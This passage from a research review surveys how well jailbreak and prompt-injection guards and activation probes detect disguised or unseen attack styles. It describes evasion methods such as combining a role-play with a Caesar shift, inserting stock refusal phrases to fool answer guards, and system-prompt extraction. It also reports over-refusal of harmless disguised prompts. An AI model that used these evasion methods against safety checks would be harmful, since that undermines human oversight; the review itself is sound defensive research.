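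The first difficulty is that two attacks can have the same z in the dictionary and look entirely different to a classifier that works on the text. For example, "write the request in a code" describes both a Caesar shift and Morse code, but a guard sees only the encoded text, and being able to read one code doesn't enable it to read the other. The person or model that writes the description also has an easier task than the guard, because they can compare the disguised request with the plain one.

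Whether a guard catches a known disguise also depends on what the disguise is combined with. Suppose the baking guard has learned to flag role-plays that mention bread and prompts that consist mostly of unreadable letters. It catches every role-play and every cipher in its training set. Then someone sends a long role-play about an old baker in which only the words "bake bread" are in a Caesar shift. The prompt doesn't visibly mention bread and is almost entirely readable, so it passes both checks. A guard that added up the signs of disguise would catch the same prompt more easily than either disguise alone. Catching each disguise separately therefore doesn't show whether a guard will catch the combination, because that depends on what the guard learned.

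Real detectors can fail in this way, as ProtectAI v2 did when Biswas hid instructions inside ordinary documents.

A developer also can't cover every mixture in training. A dictionary of 397 tactics allows about 80 billion different sets of five, even ignoring their order and the many ways to carry out each tactic. Training on combinations can therefore work only if the guard generalizes from a tiny sample of them. The gains that Qi and colleagues measured suggest that guards do generalize to some extent, but their best guard still missed about a quarter of the attacks in the reserved families. If the missed attacks are mixtures of old tactics, a guard can miss an attack even when known tactics describe it; otherwise, recombination doesn't account for everything an attacker might try.

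Even a guard that recognizes every tactic has a problem, because most tactics are not harmful in themselves. Researchers ask academic questions, novelists invent characters, and programmers ask for code that runs. A dictionary that can describe any jailbreak with five to seven entries might describe a novelist's request for a scene in a bakery just as well. Developers could check this by reconstructing harmless prompts from the same dictionary. They could also test whether a guard misses the same later attacks that the dictionary reconstructs poorly. If the fit were equally good for harmless prompts and unrelated to the guard's misses, the dictionary would be useful for generating training data but a poor guide to what the guard will catch.

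## Tests that withhold a whole style

Even the best guard Qi and colleagues trained missed about a quarter of the attacks from families withheld from training. In other tests that withhold a whole style, results range from worse than guessing to almost perfect. Differences in the classifiers' ability explain only part of that range, because some classifiers were predicting something other than harm and some withheld styles closely resembled styles used in training.

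### Five types of jailbreak, withheld in turn

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with only 110 million parameters, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. To vary the wording, they translated prompts into Spanish and back, then replaced some words with synonyms. For each test, they trained the classifier without any jailbreaks of one type, then tested it on that type.

| Withheld type | What the prompt does | Caught |
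|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more capable one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Invokes an administrator mode without restrictions | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Has the model act as if it were already jailbroken | 96% |
| Character role-play | Gives the model a part to play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Offers moral reasons for breaking the rules | 92% |

With every type in training, the classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks and missed 1.7%. With ethical appeals withheld from training, it missed 8% of them, nearly five times that rate. Ethical appeals may be harder to catch even when the classifier has trained on them, but the paper gives no separate figure for that.

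The first three types in the table all belong to one group, privilege escalation, so withholding one of them leaves two similar types in the training data. Role-play also overlaps with other types. One of the paper's examples tells the model to become "Anarchy", an AI without morals, which combines a persona with a claim to be free of restrictions. Ethical appeal is the only one of the five with no similar type in the researchers' scheme, so its 92% is the best estimate here for a whole withheld style.

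That estimate depends on the type labels. Hawkins and colleagues labeled some jailbreaks by hand and trained other classifiers to label the rest, with an accuracy above 80% for every type. That accuracy is easy to reach for a rare type. The labeled examples included 112 role-plays but only ten ethical appeals, so a classifier that never used the label "ethical appeal" would have been right at least 91% of the time. Any ethical appeal the classifiers missed stayed in the training data, and any other jailbreak they mislabeled as an ethical appeal went into the test. Both mistakes would tend to make the test easier.

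A prompt's source reveals less about whether it is a jailbreak here than in Fomin's benchmark, because 1,405 of the 1,483 jailbreaks come from the same public collection as the ordinary prompts.

The label limits what the result can show about harm, because some of the jailbreaks are templates with no request in them. One is an instruction to answer as an unrestricted user of the web forum 4chan, with a blank for the question. The prompt would still count as a jailbreak if the blank were filled with a question about bread. The classifier was therefore learning to recognize attempts to free a model from its rules, which is closer to the suspicion hypothesis than to a concept of harm. Such attempts also share vocabulary across types, and common keywords in the jailbreaks included "openai", "guidelines" and "ethics".

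The experiment also left out the disguises that change a text most, since Hawkins and colleagues used only English prompts and excluded strings of random characters. Their own augmentation changed the wording of prompts but not their style, and they did not train a model without it for comparison, so the high scores are not evidence that augmentation helps with new types.

A detector called AdvGuard did even better on withheld attacks because its classifier, unlike most guards, doesn't use the words of the queries. Nayan, Ji and colleagues built it to catch people who try to extract a chatbot's hidden system prompt over many queries (*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, 2026). AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one. Once a group of linked queries is large enough and looks unusual, a small neural network classifies the group from the strength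 and arrangement of its links. When Nayan and colleagues withheld each of four attack families from training in turn, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false positives.

The withheld families used new wording, but the network does not use wording as an input. If every family keeps rephrasing the same request, each leaves a similar pattern of links. A guard that judges a single disguised prompt cannot use such a pattern.

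### Predicting which attacks will work

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) report the lowest results in the range in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded which prompts got harmful answers from each of five chat models. They then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer.

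The probes were right on familiar methods more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then withheld the ten most successful methods one at a time. Mean accuracy on the withheld method was typically under 70% and often fell below random guessing.

These figures measure how well a probe predicts whether an attack will succeed, not how well it recognizes harm, because every prompt asked for something harmful. On a test set split evenly between successful and failed attacks, as the training data was, a perfect guard would flag every prompt and score 50% on this measure. Suppose two people use different role-plays to ask for a bread recipe, and the guarded model gives it to only one of them. The baking guard should flag both requests, but Kirch and colleagues' probe should label them differently.

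A probe can do worse than guessing if it learned a rule that is reversed for the withheld attack. For instance, longer prompts might succeed more often in the training attacks but less often in the withheld one. Chance could also explain some of the low scores. The most successful attack on the smaller Llama model worked on about 42 of the 300 requests (14%), so a balanced test of that attack would contain at most 84 prompts and have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

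Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a model, though they allow that their probes may have missed universal features. The probes did consistently better on withheld methods only for a Mistral model without safety training. These results help with predicting when a chat model will give in, but a guard doesn't need to predict that, so the low scores should not be compared with the 92% for ethical appeals.

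### Finished guards and newly written prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guards, without training any, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Every guard the paper lists was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, and Young describes it as the best at generalizing.

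Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the two sets have different proportions of harmful prompts. The public set has about 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that passed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, so it would appear to generalize badly even though it treated every prompt alike.

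Young's other totals make it possible to estimate the detection rates. The ranges in this table allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
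| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set. Llama Guard 3's measured accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the sets' different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts can account for the whole drop.

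Granite-Guardian did equally poorly on both sets, so it generalized well only in that limited sense. It correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and passed 12.5%. For the rest, more than a third, Young's software apparently found no clear verdict. In 11.1% of all its responses, Granite-Guardian wrote a substantive reply to the prompt, as if it were the chatbot. An operator who also blocked every prompt without a clear verdict would stop 87.5% of the harmful prompts, but also 34% of the harmless ones.

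Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for results on the 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard's fall is much larger than this margin, while Granite-Guardian's 6.5-point fall is within it. The margin is calculated as if the prompts were independent, although 47 of them present a request as research and 28 present one as corporate business.

Young suggests that the guards may have struggled with the new prompts because developers had trained them on the public ones, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this. The new prompts also may not use new styles. Presenting a harmful request as academic work is an old tactic, and nobody outside the companies can be sure which framings they used to train the guards.

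The requests changed along with their framing. One public prompt is a request for a script that takes over computers to mine cryptocurrency without being detected. In one new prompt, a supposed vendor asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Another is the question, "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" A guard may pass that last question because its policy allows it. The people who labeled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but their labels may not match the guards' policies. To isolate the effect of the framing, Young would have had to test the same requests in plain form. The fall shows that good results on public prompts may not carry over to other prompts, whether because of the disguise, the subject or the policy.

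### Training on plain requests alone

The most direct way to find out whether disguised examples are necessary is to leave them all out. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, did this with a defense that changes the guarded model itself. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. AttentionSwitch selects 20% of them and makes their outputs larger or smaller while the model processes the prompt. If o is a head's output, the new output is

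o′ = α · o, where α = 5^tanh(u),

and u is a learned linear function of the head's query vector, which determines where the head looks for information. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between one fifth and five. Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It teaches the heads' controls to bring about refusals of harmful prompts and normal answers to harmless ones.

Obidov and colleagues used 30 training examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. In the main version, the harmful examples were five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five requests with character strings that the GCG algorithm had optimized to defeat the model. Across five chat models and nine kinds of attack, this version rejected 96.58% of harmful prompts. A version trained on 15 plain requests rejected 96.44%.

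They also trained versions on a single kind of disguise. This table averages some of their results over the five models. PAIR is an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until it works.

| Harmful training examples | All nine kinds rejected | Written by people | PAIR | GCG strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defense) | 71.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 69.5% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
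| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| GCG strings only | 97.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 98.1% |

Most of the improvement came without any disguised examples. The models already rejected about 90% of plain harmful requests before the defense, and Obidov and colleagues used the models' own refusals as the training targets. The training probably made an existing reaction more reliable and did not have to teach the models which requests were harmful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' results with a guard that had one retrained layer also suggest that much of the ability to recognize disguised attacks exists before guard training.

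Some kinds of disguised examples did help. Training on human-written jailbreaks cut the share of attacks that got through from 3.6% to 1.7%, and it helped against GCG strings, which look nothing like them. Training on GCG strings helped against other GCG strings but was slightly worse than training on plain requests against the two more natural kinds of attack. The mixture of three kinds may have tied with plain requests because it contained only five examples of each. With 120 training examples in all, the mixture rejected 99.05% of attacks, but there is no version trained on that many plain requests to compare it with.

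The near-tie is a reason for a guard's developer to train a control without disguised examples. These results, like those in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, come from chat models and may not carry over to a small guard that is worse at interpreting disguises, so they don't show that augmentation is useless for guards.

The results also depend on which attacks were tested. Six of the nine kinds were optimized strings, one was plain requests, and none specifically tested translations or ciphers. The version trained on plain requests had an average rejection rate of 85.2% when attackers could adapt to it. Obidov and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals on ordinary instructions and on plain questions that only sound harmful, so the defense may also have made the models more likely to refuse harmless text in disguise without these measurements showing it.

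*Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes another defense that needs no examples of attacks. It takes the activations that a harmful request produces when the model refuses it, and finds directions in which to shift them to simulate what a successful jailbreak might do inside the model. A second step trains a correction that pushes the simulated activations back toward refusal and leaves those of harmless prompts alone. The two steps alternate, so the correction is repeatedly trained on new simulated attacks.

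Across three language models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. The method is still augmentation in a sense, but it changes the activations φ(x) directly, whereas ordinary augmentation changes the text x to T(x) and then computes φ(T(x)). It can therefore cover disguises that nobody has written down, as long as they affect the activations in a similar way. As training went on, the simulated activations overlapped more with those of real jailbreaks. Like AttentionSwitch, the defense steers the guarded model, so its results do not show that a separate guard would do as well.

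### A probe trained without disguises

A classifier more like a guard did much worse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks among the harmful ones. They tested it on twelve families of jailbreak and set its threshold on prompts from real users. The first column of results gives the AUROC, which is how often the probe scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. All figures are averages over the twelve families.

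| Guarded model | Attack scored above harmless prompt | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93.8% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.1% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88.9% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The probe had learned something that carried over to disguised requests, but many attacks scored only a little higher than typical harmless prompts, so a strict threshold missed them. Reporting only the first column would make the same probe look nearly ready for use.

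The source of the harmless prompts also had a large effect. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the 5% threshold on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, the probe on Llama-2 caught 95.4% of attacks instead of 70.5%, but it also flagged 19.8% of real users' prompts. Obidov and colleagues measured refusals of ordinary prompts on a similar curated set, so their defense might cause more such refusals in real use.

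The probe did far worse on one family of attacks than on average. These attacks put a harmful request in a fixed template and add an optimized string. At 5% false positives, the probe caught 0.2% of them on Llama-2, none on Llama-3 or Vicuna, and 46.6% on Mistral. A much simpler filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, caught all of them on three of the four models, but at most about a quarter of attacks across all twelve families. Flagging improbable text can catch attacks that a harm classifier misses, but it is little use against disguises that read naturally.

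Tehabsim and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness in another detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with examples of the template-and-string attack. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The pattern was the same on Vicuna. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell slightly, and detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

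The new examples replaced old ones, and removing the old ones could have caused the losses by itself. As a control, the team replaced the same prompts with ordinary harmful ones, and detection of the other families stayed at 78.9% on Llama-3 and fell only to 41.7% on Mistral. For MTK, learning one disguise did not help detect others and sometimes hurt. A guard made by fine-tuning a whole language model can adapt to a new style in more ways, so learning one disguise would not necessarily make it worse at detecting others.

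### The tests side by side

The tests by Qi and colleagues and by Tehabsim and colleagues come closest to this report's question, because both measure how well a classifier separates harmful prompts from harmless ones when it has not trained on the disguise. Their results fall in the middle of the range. Qi and colleagues' guard trained on up to 200 other strategies, while Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe trained on none. The two tests also used different attacks, models and thresholds, so the difference between their scores does not measure the benefit of augmentation.

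| Test | What was withheld | What the system predicted or did | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | One of five jailbreak types | Jailbreak or ordinary prompt | 92–100% caught | Related types stayed in training |
| Nayan and colleagues | One of four families of system-prompt extraction | Extraction attempt or normal session | 99.98% caught | The families may leave the same trace |
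| Kirch and colleagues | One of ten attack methods | Whether an attack would succeed | Mean accuracy typically under 70%, often below guessing | Every prompt was harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | Whole families of attack | Harmful or harmless prompt | 74% caught by the best guard | No harmless prompts in the withheld disguises |
| Young | Nothing deliberately; the test prompts were new | Harmful or harmless prompt | Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% | Requests changed along with their framing |
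| Obidov and colleagues | All disguises | Changed the guarded model's response | 96.44% rejected, against 96.58% with disguises in training | The models rejected 71% without any defense |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | All examples of attacks | Steered the guarded model toward refusal | Attack success mostly below 5% | The result may not carry over to a separate guard |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | All disguises | Harmful or harmless prompt | 40–71% caught at 5% false positives, 19–42% at 1% | A linear probe is much simpler than a full guard |

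## Which cues the classifiers use

A detection rate doesn't show what made a classifier flag a prompt. The probe that Tehabsim and colleagues trained without any disguised prompts still caught 40–71% of disguised attacks. It might have picked up harmful meaning, or only words and sentence patterns that survive a disguise. To find out, researchers examine a classifier's weights, or change one property of a prompt and check whether the classification changes.

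### Recognizing the dataset

Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a hidden password. The main measure was AUC (also called AUROC), on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

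When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time and pooled the results, the AUC fell to 0.912, and the share of pairs the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Pooling may account for part of the drop, since a different probe scored each withheld dataset and the best threshold for those scores varied from 0.01 to 0.73.

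A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. All prompts in a one-sided dataset have the same label, so identifying the dataset is enough to predict the label.

To see how far the probes relied on such cues, Fomin trained some on the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as role-play or email formatting. The retention of a feature measures how well its weight survives the loss of any one dataset:

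r = min over i of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w,

where w is the feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is withheld. Suppose a probe for the baking guard trains on datasets A, B and C, and B consists of baking requests inside emails:

| Feature | Weight, all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help with baking | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
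| Looks like an email | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The email feature was useful only because of dataset B. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if r is at most 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff matters a lot, since the Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Low retention doesn't prove that a cue is superficial. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detected such attempts would also lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because Mosscap contains almost all the examples of them. The same would happen to a good feature for ciphers if one dataset contained all the ciphers.

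### Removing the shortcuts

Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts on Llama, and the average AUC on the datasets with both kinds of prompt went from 0.867 to 0.866. It should have risen if the shortcuts caused the gap. Other features apparently carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies failed too, with effects on accuracy ranging from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. They included giving small datasets more weight and training the probe's inputs to remove information about which dataset a prompt came from. The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the dataset-identifying directions must also have carried information about attacks. Deleting them raised accuracy by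 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on a dataset of injections in tool outputs.

In a later paper, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the input, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUC on withheld datasets by up to about four points. On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to sort prompts into "A" and "B", without defining either, improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The model evidently already contains some of the information a probe needs for new data, but that information is hard to read at the usual position. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harm itself.

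### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Fomin also ran four released classifiers on the benchmark. Llama Guard 3 is a general guard that checks text against a list of hazards, and the other three are built to detect prompt attacks.

| Classifier | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
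| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | 82.4% |

ProtectAI v2 is the clearest example of a classifier that relies on a prompt's form. It caught nearly three quarters of the jailbreaks but flagged none of the plain harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 relies on harmful content instead. It flagged almost all openly stated harm but missed most of the harm in jailbreaks, and it did not flag prompts for the jailbreak format itself. PromptGuard 2 falls between these two, and Deepset v2 flagged nearly everything.

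The two kinds of prompt contain different requests, so Llama Guard 3's drop from 97.4% to 28.9% doesn't measure the effect of disguise alone. About a third of the jailbreak set comes from a multilingual collection of prompt injections. Some of these may only tell a model to ignore its instructions, and a guard that classifies prompts by their content could reasonably let them through.

Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2 run together would stop between 48.5% and 77.4% of these jailbreaks, depending on how many of the same jailbreaks both catch. The pair would flag at most 3.4% of harmless prompts.

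Training on disguised attacks doesn't necessarily teach a classifier to recognize the same harm in plain form. Fomin's probe correctly classified 71.1% of plain harmful requests when the two datasets containing them were withheld from training one at a time. It correctly classified only 44.6% when both were withheld, although the training data still included disguised harmful requests. Withholding both jailbreak datasets made little difference (70.8% against 69.8%), but several of the mixed datasets left in training also contain jailbreaks.

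The probe can reach a correct verdict while relying little on what the prompt requests, as one of the paper's examples shows. The prompt asks the model to play ARIA, an AI from a parallel universe without restrictions, and explain how to make "energetic materials". The ten most influential features added 59.7 to the probe's score. A feature for chemistry and explosives contributed 3.2 of that, about 5%, while one for toxic role-play contributed 15.9. Three features for foreign-language, encoded or garbled text together contributed 15.3, although the prompt is in ordinary English.

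Each feature's name summarizes the texts that activate it most, and the name may be wrong. The final probability was 0.896, which corresponds to a total score of only about 2.2. The remaining features and the constant term must therefore have canceled nearly all of the top ten features' combined score of 59.7, so the top ten alone explain the verdict poorly.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

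A more direct way to test which cues a classifier uses is to remove the harm from a prompt and keep everything else. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful questions and ordinary instructions. They then had a language model replace the harmful content of the questions but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes should have passed these harmless questions, but they passed only 8% to 37% of them.

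Wang and colleagues next reworded the harmless questions. The probes then classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so the original phrasing had caused most of the false positives. Alarming words also caused false positives, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. All the harmless training examples came from general instruction datasets, which rarely share the phrasing of the harmful questions, so training did little to keep the probes from relying on that phrasing.

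Topic is another cue. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) paired 70 harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same subject, such as adapting malware for an attack and analyzing it during an authorized investigation. Probes on five models had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary test data but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. At thresholds set on the ordinary data, they flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

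Schwarz then trained probes on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose to at least 0.980 on the three models in this experiment and stayed at 0.930 or higher on two other collections of pairs. The activations already contained the distinction, but the probes could fit their original training data without using it. The distinction may still be fairly superficial, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 on the original pairs after the same kind of training.

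There is also evidence for a more general signal of harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in each of 12 models and on three benchmarks absent from training. Finding it took only 100 labeled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts. The paper did not test adversarial prompts, so the signal may still be too weak to pick out disguised harmful content.

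In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) put the same jailbreak-style framing around 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, so only the content could tell them apart. They tested Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. On each of 15 models, they scored it by adding the share of harmful prompts it missed to the share of harmless prompts it flagged. A perfect monitor would score 0 and random guessing would score 1. Latent Guard scored between 0.78 and 0.96.

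Some versions of Latent Guard missed most of the harmful prompts, while others flagged most of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50 on the same prompts, so it used the content even inside the framing, though far from reliably.

Guards that score answers may rely on other shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines one such shortcut in nine guards. Inserting a stock refusal phrase into a harmful answer can lead a guard to label the answer harmless.

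### What different jailbreaks have in common

These results would be easier to explain if jailbreaks changed the very activations that probes read. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how 26 types of jailbreak change the activations of chat models. For each type T that worked well enough, they computed a jailbreak vector,

v_T = average over requests x of [a(T(x)) − a(x)],

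where a is the activation at the end of the prompt, in a middle layer. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A translation into Italian, which did not fool the models, gave a vector much less like the others.

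Ball and colleagues then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting one jailbreak type's vector from the model's activations. On average, 0.1% to 4.5% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working. A vector from one type generally also stopped the other types, including those that use strings of apparent nonsense, so the types seem to share part of their mechanism.

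The jailbreaks work partly by weakening the signal of harm. Ball and colleagues found a harm direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites, and most successful jailbreaks made a prompt's activations less similar to it. But jailbreaks that reduced the similarity more did not consistently succeed more often. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors left 2% of jailbreaks working on Vicuna 13B, compared with 48% when the team first removed the harm direction from those vectors. On MPT 7B, the share rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%. Weakening the signal of harm is therefore important on most of the models but can't be the whole mechanism.

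For a linear probe with weights w, the score of a disguised request is on average

w · a(T(x)) = w · a(x) + w · v_T.

If the probe's weights point along the harm direction and the jailbreak vector points partly in the opposite direction, the last term is negative, so the disguise lowers the score of every request, harmful or not. This could be why so many attacks in Tehabsim and colleagues' test scored above typical harmless prompts but below a strict threshold.

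A probe trained on jailbreaks can instead learn to treat the shared shift as a sign of an attack. It might then catch types of jailbreak that weren't in its training data, but it would be detecting the disguise rather than the request. A novelist's harmless role-play might shift the activations in the same way. The jailbreak vectors come only from harmful requests, so they can't show whether it does.

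The shared mechanism is also limited evidence about guards. Ball and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks written in Base64 or rot13, a simple letter cipher. The jailbreaks they analyzed had succeeded against the chat model whose activations they measured, and a separate guard has its own activations. Their findings do not contradict those of Kirch and colleagues, who were predicting which attempts would succeed, because jailbreaks can share one shift in activations and still differ in what makes a particular attempt work.

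### Harmless prompts in attack form

Several developers, including Sangfor, train on disguised harmless examples so that disguise alone doesn't predict the label. An early test of this remedy used a chat model. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 prompts with answers. Its disguised prompts combine tactics from real conversations, and about half of them are harmless. The experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions together with different parts of the collection:

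| Safety examples in training | Harmless disguised prompts refused | Attacks that succeeded, WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeeded, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Disguised harmful | 54.8% | 1.0% | 44.3% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 2.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |

Training on disguised attacks alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in similar disguises. The training data caused these refusals, since the model trained without safety examples refused almost none of the same prompts. Adding harmless examples to the training data eliminated nearly all of these refusals, and the model let through only slightly more attacks of the same kind.

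The last column shows a more surprising result for DAN (short for "do anything now"), a separate set of jailbreaks that people wrote. These attacks succeeded much less often after the model had also trained on disguised *harmless* prompts. When disguise no longer predicts the label, the model may have to learn more about the request, which could help with other disguises. But adding the harmless prompts probably also roughly doubled the number of disguised examples, so the extra data could account for some of the improvement.

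Guard developers have begun training on disguised harmless prompts as well as disguised harmful ones. The training data in *WildGuard* include 15,778 disguised harmful prompts and 15,750 disguised harmless ones. The paper's ablation removes both kinds together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless ones. When Qi and colleagues left out only the disguised harmless prompts, their guard blocked more harmless prompts, but they measured this on undisguised prompts.

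The most informative ablation comes from prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes to tell when an AI agent had just read an injected instruction. In the usual training data, only attacks have the format of an attack, and they also occur at particular points in a conversation. The team added two kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same task without an injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice in an attack's format. The classifier stayed the same, and the figures are medians over six models:

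| Added to the training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions to people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each addition mainly reduced the false positives caused by the cue it targeted. Clean twins did little about those caused by the attack format, and look-alikes left many at suspicious points in the conversation. The last column is encouraging because false positives on harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting, fell by more than two thirds even though no probe had trained on such instructions.

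The harmless look-alikes in training all had the same format, so Kale and Vishwanath tested harmless notices in two other formats, which the probe had seen only in attacks. The probe trained on the usual data flagged 92% of these notices, and the one trained with all the additions flagged 49%. In the format used by the training look-alikes, the rate fell from 95% to 11%. The probe had learned more than an exception for one format, but only about half of the improvement carried over to the other two.

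In applications absent from training, the remedy also reduced detection of injections without any special format. At the default threshold, the same classifier caught 89% of these injections after the usual training but 58% after training with the additions. In applications included in training, it caught nearly all such injections with either training set.

Passing this kind of test also doesn't require much understanding. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple word-counting filter on the same data, and the share of harmless look-alikes it flagged in familiar applications fell from 81% to 4%. A guard that lets through harmless text in a known disguise may likewise have learned which words usually appear with that disguise in an attack.

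The harmless training examples also have to share the right cue with the attacks. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on harmless prompts that sounded alarming, then set the threshold using other prompts of that kind. At that threshold, one probe caught many more harmful prompts than the chat models refused. It also flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, while the chat models refused about 4% of those prompts. The probe had come to rely less on alarming words, but it still relied on jailbreak form. Developers can add harmless role-plays and ciphers to the training data once they know that attackers use those styles, but they can't do this for a style that no one has used yet.

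## Translations and ciphers

A role-play or a paraphrase still consists of words the guard was trained on. A translation or a cipher replaces those words, so the guard has to decode the request before it can classify it. It can fail at either step. A guard that passes a harmful request in French may be unable to decode French, or it may decode the request but have learned to flag only English ones.

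### Who can read the disguise

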